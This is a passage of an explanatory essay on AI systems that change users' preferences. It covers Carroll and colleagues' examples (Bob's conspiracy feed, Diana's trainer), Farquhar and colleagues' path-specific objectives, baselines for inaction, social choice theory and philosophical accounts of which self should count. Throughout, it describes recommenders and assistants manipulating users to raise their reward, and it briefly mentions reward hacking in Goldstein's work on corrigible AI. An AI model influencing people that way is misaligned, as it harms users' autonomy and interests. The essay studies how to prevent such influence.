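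A real company would have to estimate those preferences. The researchers therefore trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories, using only the lists that users saw and the items they picked, and used it to predict how a new recommender would change people. A penalised recommender trained inside this model scored 15.52 on the true users, close to the 16.05 above, while an unpenalised one scored 3.36. The model ranked the two correctly, but it rated the unpenalised one at 7.17, more than twice its true score, and so greatly understated its harm.

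The method also requires the designer to know how preferences translate into choices. The researchers chose a simulation in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change people, and they don't claim that this would happen in every real setting. They accept that the method is conservative too, because any list of safe shifts leaves out some harmless ones, and the recommender is penalized for those as well.

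### Removing the motive

An AI could also be free to influence people but gain nothing by doing so. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) divide the world into ordinary parts and "delicate" ones. A part, such as someone's political beliefs, is delicate if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately manipulating it can easily do harm.

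When the AI evaluates an action, it calculates the consequences as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action. The score for action $a$ is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}$$

which is the total reward if the AI takes $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$, while the delicate state $Z$ takes the values it would have had under the default action $\bar a$. The AI still counts the effects of its action that run through the rest of the world. It ignores those that run through the person's preferences.

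This goes further than natural-shift reward, which replaces the person who scores the results but still lets the AI benefit from how a changed person behaves. If we treat the thirsty man's target as delicate, the AI calculates that he will keep drinking one unit whatever it says to him, so it has no reason to frighten him.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot could push them into a river. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes the person and takes the short path. A robot that treats the person's position as delicate plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it takes the long one.

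In a version where the robot acts at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short path. The researchers see this as an advantage, because the robot adapts to changes it didn't seek. But a robot that calculates this way would also have no reason to pull the person out, because lacking a motive to influence someone doesn't make it care what happens to them.

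The method therefore makes people safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", Farquhar and colleagues' term for a state where actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling and even being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. Stability is hard to prove, though one harmful example is enough to disprove it.

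Their second experiment shows what happens without it. They took the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, in which users grow more interested in whatever topics they see, and treated the users' interests as delicate. They tried three defaults: keeping interests as they started, letting them develop under random recommendations, and assuming that each user's preference for their favourite topic strengthens slightly at each step. All three slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often.

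Penalizing influence and removing the incentive for it both leave the AI with plenty to do, but neither guarantees that it won't change people. A recommender that is penalized for influence can still change people if the extra engagement outweighs the penalty. One with no incentive to change people can still do so by doing its task well.

### Doing nothing is also a choice

All these methods measure influence against a default, and the default can determine the answer. Suppose Bob's feed already shows conspiracy theories in a share $q$ of steps because they are popular, and we call this "doing nothing". Natural Bob accepts a different share $p$ only if

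$$10 - 110p \ge 10 - 110q,$$

which means that $p$ can't exceed $q$. Influenced Bob accepts it only if $200p - 100 \ge 200q - 100$, which means that $p$ can't fall below $q$. The only share both accept is $q$ itself. If the default is no conspiracy theories, unanimous improvement protects natural Bob completely. If the default is constant conspiracy theories, it keeps them coming. When two selves want opposite things, the rule preserves whatever the designer called inaction.

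A feed has no obvious baseline for what users would prefer without its influence. In their 2022 recommender study, Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare each user with a version of that user who could see and weigh everything on offer. No such person exists, so they use random recommendations instead. But these influence people too. In their simulation, the preferences of users who saw random items drifted in the opposite direction from those of users who saw the trained recommenders' choices. On a real platform, a random sample reflects what people upload, so the baseline user would see mostly football if most posts were about football.

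An AI tutor raises a different difficulty. Without it, the pupil might have a textbook, a human teacher, a rival app or nothing. A tutor that is only better than nothing could pass every self's test and still be worse than the teacher it replaced. If the school has already dismissed the teacher, the pupil really would have nothing without the AI, so the baseline would be accurate but still too easy to beat.

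The baseline also becomes harder to define the longer someone uses the AI. After two years of daily conversations, the AI's silence may upset a person more than anything it could say. Measuring from the first day avoids this problem, but then the designer has to know what the person would have been like after two years without the AI. Measuring from today is easier, but it makes all the influence the AI has already had part of the baseline.

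Other AI systems complicate this further, because if Bob uses five apps, his natural course without any one of them still includes the influence of the other four. All five could comply with the ban on influence and still jointly influence him.

### When doing almost nothing is the right price

Caution can still be reasonable. Carroll and colleagues point out that unanimous improvement is the only objective they compare that rules out every policy that would leave any self worse off than if the system had never existed, provided the scores and the baseline are right. If no action passes its test, they suggest, the designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. They also think more caution about influence is needed where inaction is hard to define, which is a fair reply to much of the previous section.

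The best argument for caution is that wrongly withholding help is easier to correct than wrongly changing someone. An assistant can offer the help later, but a person it has changed may no longer want the change undone. Giving the earlier self a veto does little harm by comparison, especially where a system talks to millions of people and would repeat the same mistake with all of them.

That argument is weaker when help can't wait. A pupil who misses the years when reading comes easily can't get them back, and someone in despair at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to. In these cases inaction is as hard to reverse as influence. Yet the ban would require a chatbot to refuse to lift a suicidal person's mood, because doing so would change their self.

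The case for strictness is therefore strongest for changes that are lasting, contested and unnecessary for the task. A shopping assistant can do its job without altering anyone's politics, so forbidding it to do so barely limits what it can do. Farquhar and colleagues apply this selective approach in their news simulation, treating users' interests as delicate but letting the recommender build users' loyalty by serving them well. This leaves the AI plenty to do, but it requires someone to decide which parts of a person the AI may change.

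## Does every choice fail, or only the ones tried so far?

Every objective examined so far has a fault, but a better one might exist. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on five small examples. Four of the examples are familiar: Bob and the conspiracy theories, Derek the reluctant poet, the reader who can be shown clickbait, and the man who drinks less water than he means to.

The fifth is about Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but when she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired and won't want it.

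The table gives the best policy under each objective and Carroll and colleagues' verdict on it: ✓ for desirable, ~ for roughly desirable, ? for hard to assess and ✗ for undesirable. "Acts" means the AI influences the person, and "nothing" includes serving ordinary news. Some entries depend on how long the interaction lasts.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana | Thirsty man | Resulting failure |
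|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | acts ✗ | nothing ✓ | acts at last step only ✓ | acts ? | nothing ~ | changes people to raise their scores |
| Final reward | acts ✗ | acts until last step ✗ | nothing ✓ | acts ? | nothing ~ | changes people to raise their scores |
| Initial reward | nothing ✓, or acts ✗ if he starts as a believer | acts ✗ | acts ✗ | nothing ~, or acts ? if she starts energised | acts ? | lock-in, or changes later selves regret |
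| Privileged reward | ✓ or ✗, depending on the self chosen | ✓ or ✗ | ✓ or ✗ | ~ or ? | acts ? | the same, if the designer picks badly |
| Natural-shift reward | nothing ✓ | acts ✗ | acts ✗ | nothing ~ | acts ? | changes later selves regret |
| Myopic reward | nothing ✓, or acts ✗ if he is a believer | acts ✗ | acts ✗ | nothing ~, or acts ? if she is energised | acts ✗ | lock-in, and harm that arrives late |
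| Ban on influence | nothing ✓ | nothing ✓ | nothing ✓ | nothing ~ | nothing ~ | excessive conservatism |
| Unanimous improvement | nothing ✓ | nothing ✓ | nothing ✓ | nothing ~ | acts ? | excessive conservatism |

Derek's entry under final reward is the strangest. The AI keeps him writing poetry, which he hates, until the last step. It then stops, his old ambition returns, and he gives all that poetry a high score.

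The verdicts are Carroll and colleagues' own judgements, and they accept that readers may object to them. Where several policies tie for best, they list the one that looks worst. The thirsty man gets a ✗ under myopic reward because all the AI's actions score the same over a horizon of one step, so the table shows the worst-looking one.

Six of the eight objectives have at least one ✗. The two most cautious have none, because Carroll and colleagues consider doing nothing at least roughly desirable in all five examples. To show that these two fail, we need an example where inaction is clearly bad, such as the pupil who would come to love maths but whose present self vetoes the lessons. The paper's argument against the cautious objectives is therefore weaker than its argument against the others, and it depends on how much help one expects from an AI.

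The unanimous improvement rule becomes trivial only when a person's possible selves disagree enough. Taylor, who was stuck between two careers, gets help under this rule because every possible Taylor prefers either career to staying stuck. *Constructive Alignment*, which builds on the paper, therefore goes too far when it takes the result for this rule to show that robustness alone "collapses alignment into triviality".

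### What the counterexamples prove

Each of the eight counterexamples proves that one objective can fail. Infinitely many objectives remain, because any function that scores a course of events is an objective. Carroll and colleagues describe their examples as "proofs of existence" of failures, and conclude only that a straightforward solution "may not exist". The examples also don't show how often an objective would fail in practice. The paper includes the cooking game because one reviewer asked for something more realistic.

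Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, offers more candidates. Suppose we treat the two Bobs as two voters and let each score all ten steps. If the AI shows conspiracy theories $k$ times, natural Bob's total is $100 - 110k$ and influenced Bob's is $200k - 1000$. Four well-known rules then give four different answers:

| Rule | Times shown | Times shown if natural Bob's scores were ten times larger |
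|---|---|---|
| Maximise the sum of the two totals | 10 | 0 |
| Minimise the larger regret | 7 | 1 |
| Maximise the lower total | 4 | 1 |
| Maximise the product of gains over inaction | 0 | 0 |

A Bob's regret is how far his total falls short of the best he could have had. With seven showings, natural Bob's regret is 770 and influenced Bob's is 600. With six, the larger of the two regrets would be 800. Under the last rule, the AI leaves Bob alone because no policy makes both Bobs better off.

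The first three rules compare the two Bobs' numbers, so whoever sets the scale largely determines the answer, as the right-hand column shows. Carroll and colleagues reject minimising regret for this reason. They also looked briefly at rules like the remaining ones, and say these didn't seem to handle influence any better than the eight in their table. This is more evidence against an easy answer, but it covers only rules that someone has tried.

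### How this differs from Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting covers every rule of a certain kind, including those nobody has thought of. It concerns rules that turn individuals' rankings of three or more alternatives into a single ranking for the group. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) lists the four conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
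- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four. As *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains, only dictatorships satisfy the other requirements. The two results therefore have different logical forms:

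- **Arrow:** for every rule, at least one of the listed conditions fails.
- **Carroll and colleagues:** for each of eight objectives, there is an example where it does badly.

Arrow stated his conditions explicitly, so anyone who dislikes his conclusion can choose which condition to give up, and a large literature explores the results. Carroll and colleagues give no such list and instead judge each policy by whether it seems acceptable, so a critic can reject a verdict without finding a mistake in the mathematics.

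One might try to prove a general result by treating a person's selves as the voters in Arrow's impossibility theorem. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats the influences that shape an individual in a similar way, and concludes that people either follow one influence fanatically or become inconsistent by compromising between several. In Arrow's terms, initial reward and privileged reward each make one self a dictator.

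But Arrow's theorem takes the voters as given, while an AI can affect which selves come to exist. The theorem also doesn't allow comparisons of how strongly different voters feel. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) suggests that this restriction may not apply to AI systems. But whether such comparisons make sense between one person's selves is the point in dispute. Unanimous improvement avoids the theorem in another way, because it doesn't rank every pair of policies.

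*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) proves an impossibility theorem about combining objectives that discount the future at different rates. Suppose two objectives start with equal weight, and with each step of delay one halves the weight of a reward while the other reduces it by a tenth. Ten steps later, the second counts about 357 times as much as the first. A planner that started afresh then with equal weights would abandon its original plan. To stay consistent, it has to remember how much time has passed, so its rewards must depend on history as well as on the present state. The impossibility disappears if both objectives discount at the same rate. A comparable theorem about people whose preferences change would have to state its conditions just as exactly.

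Even a proof that every choice fails wouldn't make the problem hopeless. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concludes that no unique voting rule can treat all raters equally. Companies still train chatbots despite this result, and countries still hold elections despite Arrow's theorem. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which self should count.

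### Diana and Bob have the same mathematics

In the comparison table, each objective recommends the same action for Bob as for Diana. It has to, because the two models are identical apart from the names:

| | Do nothing | Nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana's score | 10 | −100 |
| Energised Diana's score | −100 | 100 |
| Diana at the next step | tired | energised |

Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but to get Diana off the couch, since she will be glad of it afterwards. Now take any rule $f$ that chooses a policy using only the model's states, selves, actions, transitions and scores. The two models differ only in their labels, so

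$$f(M_{\text{Bob}}) = f(M_{\text{Diana}})$$

once we match up the labels. Anyone who holds both judgements must therefore reject every such rule, including rules that nobody has invented yet. This is a much more general result than eight counterexamples.

It depends on both judgements, though, and Carroll and colleagues adopt them only for the sake of argument. They themselves consider nudging Diana hard to assess and leaving her alone roughly desirable, because she may have every right not to be bothered. By those verdicts, a rule that recommends inaction in both cases gets both right. The argument has no force against someone who thinks Diana's refusal should stand even when she is tired.

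The argument also doesn't rule out objectives written for particular cases. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI that starts at random with either Bob or Diana, and claim that every objective must then get one of them wrong. This is true only if the objective can't use the labels. A designer could write one that counts natural Bob's scores for conspiracy theories and energised Diana's scores for exercise. Carroll and colleagues accept that this works for simple examples but doubt that anyone could do it for a social media feed, which may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics.

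### Does the model leave out what matters?

An obvious objection is that Bob and Diana look identical only because the model omits their differences. Bob changes by absorbing false claims and Diana by exercising. She may also have signed up for the trainer and be able to turn it off. If the model included these facts, a rule that ignores any self created through false beliefs would discard influenced Bob's scores and keep energised Diana's.

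Carroll and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that designers can't in practice collect everything relevant, and that a system could easily learn the same scores for both cases. These are good reasons to expect trouble with real systems, but the objection still holds in principle. Their argument shows the limits of rules that use this model, and a richer model might support a better rule.

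The designer would still have to know which facts to add. Suppose the trainer's user is recovering from an eating disorder, and the trainer's nudges turn exercise into a compulsion that she is grateful for. She signed up, nobody lied to her, and her scores match Diana's. Most people would want the trainer to stop. Adding her medical history would distinguish her from Diana, but the designer would think of adding it only after judging that the cases differ. *Constructive Alignment* also holds that, once preferences can change, alignment remains underdetermined until someone assumes which preferences should count.

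More accurate scores wouldn't remove the need for such facts. Perhaps nudges only mildly annoy tired Diana, and she should score them at −5 instead of −100. She would still rank every policy just as natural Bob does, so a rule that uses only each self's rankings would treat the two cases alike. Real-time reward uses the size of the scores, but over three or more steps it recommends influence in both cases.

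### Could we make the self part of the world?

Engineers sometimes propose a simpler fix. If Bob's self affects how he evaluates things, we can treat it as part of the state of the world and use one reward function that depends on it. The trouble is that each situation Bob can be in already has two scores:

| Bob at the time | AI's action | Natural Bob's score | Influenced Bob's score |
|---|---|---|---|
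| Natural | nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Natural | shows conspiracies | −100 | 100 |
| Influenced | nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | shows conspiracies | −100 | 100 |

A single reward function can assign only one number to each row. Real-time reward uses the score of whichever Bob is living through the moment, which gives 10, −100, −100 and 100. Privileged reward uses natural Bob's column throughout.

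Carroll and colleagues therefore see two ways to read the proposal. If it means real-time reward, it has all the faults of real-time reward, and the designer also has to justify using Bob's self before each action and ignoring his self after it. If it leaves open how to fill in the rows, the designer still faces the original problem.

A more ambitious version of the proposal puts the whole history into the state and gives the AI its entire score at the last step. Carroll and colleagues use this construction to prove that any objective can become an ordinary decision problem, but the designer still has to choose the objective. Suppose the AI shows Bob, who starts as his natural self, three conspiracy theories in three steps. Its final score is 100 if the designer chose real-time reward, 300 for final reward and −300 for initial reward. Doing nothing for three steps scores 30 in each case.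 A standard planning algorithm would solve all three problems correctly, and would influence Bob under real-time and final reward.

Some objectives don't require the full history in the state. Real-time reward, for example, requires only the person's current self. The theorem as stated doesn't cover unanimous improvement or the ban on influence, because they restrict which policies the AI may use rather than simply scoring each course of events.

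### Would dropping an assumption help?

Perhaps the model's assumptions cause the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues make four that a critic might want to drop.

The analysis assumes that designers know what it means for the AI to do nothing, and dropping this assumption would only make things worse. Natural-shift reward, the ban on influence and unanimous improvement all need that baseline, so we couldn't apply them without it. The other five choices would work and fail exactly as before.

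They also count only selves that the AI could bring about. We could add others, such as a perfectly informed Bob who will never exist, but this makes no difference to most of the objectives. Under unanimous improvement, he would be one more self with a veto. Under privileged reward, the designer can already choose him, so adding him helps only if there is a good reason to let him decide.

The third assumption is that the designer knows every self's scores and how each action changes people. Real designers would have to learn this from data. Carroll and colleagues sketch a method that groups people in the same cognitive state, learns one reward function for each group, and estimates from records how people move between states. The method assumes that different people can share a cognitive state and change in the same ways, and it needs a way to observe each person's state.

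Dropping this third assumption can't make a failing objective work, because a method that works without such knowledge would also work for a designer who had it and ignored it. If full knowledge doesn't settle whether to side with natural or influenced Bob, imperfect knowledge of their scores won't either.

The last assumption, that selves score the AI's actions but not their own changes, is the most promising one to drop. Natural Bob could then object to becoming a believer and tired Diana could welcome becoming energised, and a rule could treat the two cases differently on that basis. But influenced Bob might approve of his conversion as strongly as natural Bob objects to it, and the designer would have to decide whose view of the change should count.

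## Is there a principled way to say which self should count?

A designer can't use the scores to decide whether an AI should side with natural Bob or influenced Bob, and so needs a reason from outside the model. Philosophers have looked for one in when a preference is held, how it came about, and what the person would want under better conditions. Most of them write about people choosing for themselves, but a designer chooses for someone else, so even a good account of which life goes best for Bob may not entitle an AI to steer him towards it.

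### Do past desires still count?

The reluctant poet Derek comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where Parfit describes a desire of his own. When he was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. Now that he is older and has lost the desire, he asks whether it still gives him a reason to write poems.

It matters whether an earlier desire was conditional. Someone who books a table for eight o'clock usually wants the meal only if they will be hungry, so cancelling when they aren't does their earlier self no wrong. Other desires have no such condition. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) gives the example of wanting to be honest and healthy in the future, even if one has become dishonest and lazy by then. Natural Bob's objection to conspiracy theories is also unconditional, because it applies to the times when he will believe them.

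The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide what to do partly by what one wanted ten years ago. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) discusses a case that Brandt attributes to Parfit and Griffin. Bill, a lifelong atheist, has taken pride in facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If past desires never count, he should call one, which many people find hard to accept.

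Pettigrew answers that Bill's values probably haven't changed. Fear has stopped him from acting on them, as a craving can stop a dieter from keeping to a diet. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, who finds God after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. Few people would object to her calling a priest, because her values really have changed.

This helps with Alice. If her request for fast food is like Bill's wish for a priest, refusing it serves values she still holds, and no past self has to overrule a present one. If she is like Brenda, refusing would be lock-in. Her request is the same in both cases, so the assistant can't tell from it which one applies.

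Pettigrew does think past selves can matter. Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics, at a university place she owes partly to those years of work. Pettigrew argues that she is allowed to give her earlier wishes some weight, just as a woman may consider the hopes of a dead grandmother who made sacrifices for her. Whether she does so is up to her. An assistant that steered her back towards music would be making that choice for her, for the sake of a past self who no longer exists and to whom she may not think she owes anything.

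### Judging each life by the person who leads it

*Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), also by Bykvist, describes someone who would prefer to be single if they married, and would prefer to be married if they stayed single. Asking which life this person would prefer doesn't help, because it is always the one they didn't choose. Bykvist's solution is to ignore how people would feel about lives they never lead. If $u_x(y)$ is how much the person leading life $x$ favours life $y$, then life $x$ is better for them than life $y$ when

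$$u_x(x) > u_y(y).$$

This rule gives a good answer in Derek's case. He would hate a poet's life while leading it, so his ambition can't make that life good for him. But the rule gives a bad answer in Bob's case. Natural Bob scores a step without conspiracy theories at 10, and influenced Bob scores a step with them at 100, so the rule ranks the life with them as better.

Bykvist's view doesn't require converting Bob, though. The 2007 paper assumes that attitudes stay constant within each life and sets aside conflicts over time. It also assumes that someone has already filtered out desires that aren't rational, autonomous and authentic. Influenced Bob's desires might not survive that filter, but then it is the filter that protects natural Bob.

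In the ten-step example, Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI should do nothing, since both selves prefer that. Bykvist's rule instead favours influence, because it compares the original self's 5 for inaction with the influenced self's 20 for influence.

Bykvist rejects the principle that one life is better for you than another if you would prefer it whichever of the two you led. Suppose that in one life you would be gloomy and detest both lives equally, and in the other you would be cheerful and love both equally. Neither self prefers one life to the other, yet the cheerful life seems clearly better for you. Bykvist accepts that it is better even if both selves slightly prefer the gloomy life.

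The example is persuasive about well-being, but it doesn't show that an assistant may turn a gloomy person into a cheerful one against their will. In the ten-step case, both selves object. One can therefore agree with Bykvist about which life is better and with Carroll and colleagues about what the AI should do.

### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew thinks more than one self should count. He compares a person to a company made up of their past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. In his view, the present self should choose the option with the highest weighted average of the selves' utilities, which measure how much each self values an outcome.

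In his main example, Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She rates police work at 3 now but would come to rate it at 10 if she did it. She rates conservation at 5 now and would still do so if she chose it. If her present self has weight $w$ and her future self has weight $1-w$, police work is worth $3w + 10(1-w)$. This is more than the 5 for conservation when $w$ is below 5/7.

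A simplified version for Bob gives natural Bob a fixed weight $w$ and influenced Bob $1-w$, and lets both of them score everything. Per step, doing nothing is worth

$$10w - 100(1-w) = 110w - 100$$

and showing conspiracy theories is worth

$$-100w + 100(1-w) = 100 - 200w.$$

The AI does nothing only when natural Bob's weight $w$ satisfies $310w > 200$, which means $w$ must be above about 0.65, so with equal weights it converts him.

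Pettigrew's actual rule counts only the preferences of selves that exist in the outcome being evaluated. If the AI does nothing, influenced Bob never exists, so his −100 drops out and inaction is worth 10. Showing conspiracy theories is still worth $100 - 200w$, where $w$ is natural Bob's weight, so inaction is now better as long as $w$ is above 0.45. With equal weights, the AI leaves Bob alone. The verdict can therefore depend on whether the preferences of a self that never exists should count.

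The weights themselves are harder to justify. If each self were weighted by how long it lasts, the AI could give a self more weight by keeping it in existence. Over ten steps of conspiracy theories, natural Bob would last for one step and influenced Bob for nine, so influenced Bob would get nine times the weight.

Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on the weights, but he suggests giving more weight to selves who share your memories, beliefs and values, or whose sacrifices benefited you. Weighting by shared values would favour natural Bob if he is the one who arrives, but if Bob arrives as a believer, it would favour the believer and the AI would keep him that way.

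Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, makes a similar point. Pettigrew's character Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that once retired he would prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving more weight to selves closer to his present one supports committing the money. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will later want to give to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give more weight to Fernanda's later, more generous values. Pettigrew's theory allows that too, because it requires little of the weights given to different selves except that they add up to one. Burri still recommends the book because she doubts that any work in decision theory could offer much more practical guidance.

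A weight also means nothing until the selves' scores are on a common scale. In the fixed-weight version, natural Bob would need a weight of about 0.95 if all of influenced Bob's scores were ten times larger, but 0.15 would be enough if they were ten times smaller. Pettigrew spends a chapter on how to put different selves on one scale, but a designer can't interpret a weight of 0.65 without a reliable way to do this.

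Diana's scores match Bob's, so the formula can treat them differently only if their weights differ. Someone who wants the AI to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana off the couch must give natural Bob a weight above 0.65 and tired Diana a weight below it. The formula then gives the right answer in both cases, but only because the designer decided them before setting the weights.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein has applied Pettigrew's approach to an AI's own goals, hoping to build an AI that lets people change those goals. He has to deal with reward hacking, and one of his suggestions is to penalise what he calls "utility sweetening". Weighting a user's selves raises a similar problem, because a fixed weight doesn't stop the AI from producing a self with inflated scores.

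### Does it matter how a preference came about?

People who side with natural Bob and energised Diana are probably thinking about how each of them changed. Several philosophers have tried to say which origins make a preference suspect. We can test their answers on a harder case, in which a concert pianist permanently loses the use of her left hand and her assistant could encourage her to take up teaching. She now sees teaching as defeat, but within a year she would love it and be grateful for the encouragement.

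In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster considers such a preference suspect when the adjustment happens without the person's awareness, and he distinguishes this from deliberately training yourself to be content with what is available.

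By this test, the pianist's love of teaching is suspect if it grew because thinking about concerts hurt too much, and acceptable if she set out to cultivate it. The test would count against influenced Bob only if his feed had left him little else to watch, and he had plenty of other options. It doesn't count against energised Diana either, because she isn't adapting to a limit. Elster was explaining how people adapt to limits, but an AI can change someone while leaving all their options open.

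Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences in a 2009 paper. Everyone's options are limited, and a forty-year-old who no longer wants to be an Olympic gymnast isn't deceiving himself. Bruckner argues that an adapted preference can be worth pursuing if the person endorses it. The pianist's love of teaching and Diana's enthusiasm for exercise both pass this test. So does Influenced Bob's taste for conspiracy theories, unless his endorsement counts only once he knows the theories are false.

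Endorsement is a sensible test for someone whose circumstances have changed by accident. It is a much weaker test when an AI is choosing among possible changes, because the AI can favour those that people will endorse afterwards.

The same difficulty affects nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. Their defenders say that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew reports that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein worry about nudges towards experiences that change people's values. People may approve of such a nudge afterwards only because it changed them. Bob, Diana and the pianist all refuse if we ask them beforehand and approve if we ask them afterwards, so the test's answer depends on when we ask and doesn't distinguish between the three cases.

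Later approval is weak evidence even without manipulation. Pettigrew imagines choosing between a spy thriller and a romance, knowing that you will be glad to have read whichever you pick. Being glad you read the thriller therefore can't be a reason to choose it over the romance. Likewise, influenced Bob would be glad that the AI showed him conspiracy theories, but natural Bob would be just as glad that it hadn't. Pettigrew would instead compare how highly each Bob rates the outcome he gets, and also consider present Bob's view, but that again requires weights for the different selves and a common scale for their ratings.

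In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach you something you couldn't have learned any other way and also change what you care about. You can't decide whether to have one by imagining how much you would value the result, because you don't yet know what valuing it would be like. She suggests basing the decision on whether you want to discover who you would become.

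Diana differs from the other two because she has been energised many times and remembers it, so even when tired she can judge what she is refusing. That is a reason to respect her refusal, although many people wanted a principle that would get her off the couch. The pianist can't know what it would be like to love teaching, but an assistant could ask whether she wants to find out. Bob presumably doesn't want to find out what being a conspiracy theorist is like.

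Pettigrew replies to Paul that not knowing your future values is a form of uncertainty, so you can assign probabilities to the values you might come to have. The pianist could ask other injured musicians, and an assistant with records of thousands of them might predict her feelings better than she could. Paul objects that a choice based on statistics about other people isn't authentically your own. Whoever is right, the pianist would be relying on a forecast from the same system that would be changing her.

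Nora Ammann, who writes on AI and legitimate value change, judges a change by how it happens. Roughly, a change is legitimate if people can take an active part in it and can still question and redirect it. By this test, Bob's conversion is illegitimate if the AI keeps showing him the videos so that he never gets a chance to reconsider. Diana's change is legitimate if she chose the trainer and can switch it off. The pianist's change is legitimate if the assistant tells her what it is doing and stops when she asks.

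This comes closest to the verdicts most people want, and it gives a designer something to build, such as an off switch that works. But it is hard to apply in borderline cases. Children can't refuse to learn to read, yet reading later helps them question what adults tell them. A contented cult member may be free to leave but never think of it. A designer would have to decide whether someone who never questions a change is still able to question it, and the AI may be the reason they never do.

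### Can people's own standards decide?

We could ask people which changes to their preferences they want, instead of judging those changes from outside. The economist David George argued in *Preference Pollution* (2001) that markets can give people preferences they would prefer not to have, as when an advertisement makes a dieter want cake. Matija Franklin and colleagues, in a 2022 paper on preference change and AI, also call attention to such meta-preferences and distinguish permissible change from manipulation.

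The attraction of following meta-preferences is that an AI could help people change their values in ways they already want. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he wishes he valued seriousness slightly less. Spending time with his friend Gail would have that effect, so an AI could help him by encouraging the friendship. Natural Bob has no wish to become a believer, so the same AI could leave him alone.

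An AI can pass this test by changing someone in small steps. Suppose we measure Bob's belief in conspiracy theories from 0 to 10, and at every point he is open-minded enough to accept a change of one point. The AI moves him from 0 to 1 with his approval. At 1, he approves a move to 2, and so on until he reaches 10, which he would have rejected at 0.

Requiring the original Bob to approve the whole series of changes would block this. It would also stop a pupil who likes comics from coming to love difficult novels by equally small steps, if that outcome didn't appeal to her first self. And it risks lock-in, because the first self would judge every later change.

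The AI could also change the meta-preference first. It might persuade Bob that an intelligent person welcomes having his whole outlook overturned, and then overturn it with his full approval. To rule this out, we would have to ask whether he wanted his meta-preferences changed, which appeals to a higher-level preference that the AI could also influence. We can stop at some level, but then we need another reason to trust the preferences at that level.

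Higher-level preferences are not necessarily better, either. A gay man brought up to be ashamed may wish he didn't desire men, and the wish, rather than the desire, deserves suspicion. Pettigrew objects that theories that let higher-level preferences veto ordinary ones give them too much authority.

### What would a better-informed Bob want?

Another approach gives authority to hypothetical preferences. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth analysed moral judgements as claims about how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, applies a related idea to AI. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that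 their wishes then agreed.

This works quite well for Bob. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, so a fully informed believer would probably stop believing them and agree with natural Bob. But tired Diana has no such mistake to correct, because she already knows that exercise is good for her and still wants to be left alone. We could idealise away her tiredness, but that amounts to choosing energised Diana.

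Bykvist doubts that full information would generally make a person's possible selves agree. What someone would want with all the facts still depends on their character, and a different life may produce a different character. Information does help when someone wants something only if they will go on wanting it. For example, a single person who learns that they would dislike being married may stop wanting to marry. But someone who values marriage as a sacred ideal may want it regardless of how they would feel later, and learning the facts needn't change that.

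Defining ideal preferences as those that track what is really worth wanting could avoid the disagreement, but Bykvist points out that the preferences would then add no guidance. We would have to know what is worth wanting to tell which preferences are ideal, and if we knew that, we could aim at it directly.

Extrapolation also has to start from some version of the person. Influenced Bob may wish to become a more fearless investigator of hidden plots, so making him more like the person he wishes to be could take him further from natural Bob. The result could also depend on the order in which a person meets the arguments. Someone who studies the best case for a religion before the best case against it may end up with different views from someone who studies them in the reverse order. An AI that works out what Bob would want after reflection has to choose a starting point and an order, and nobody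 can ask the ideal Bob whether the result is right.

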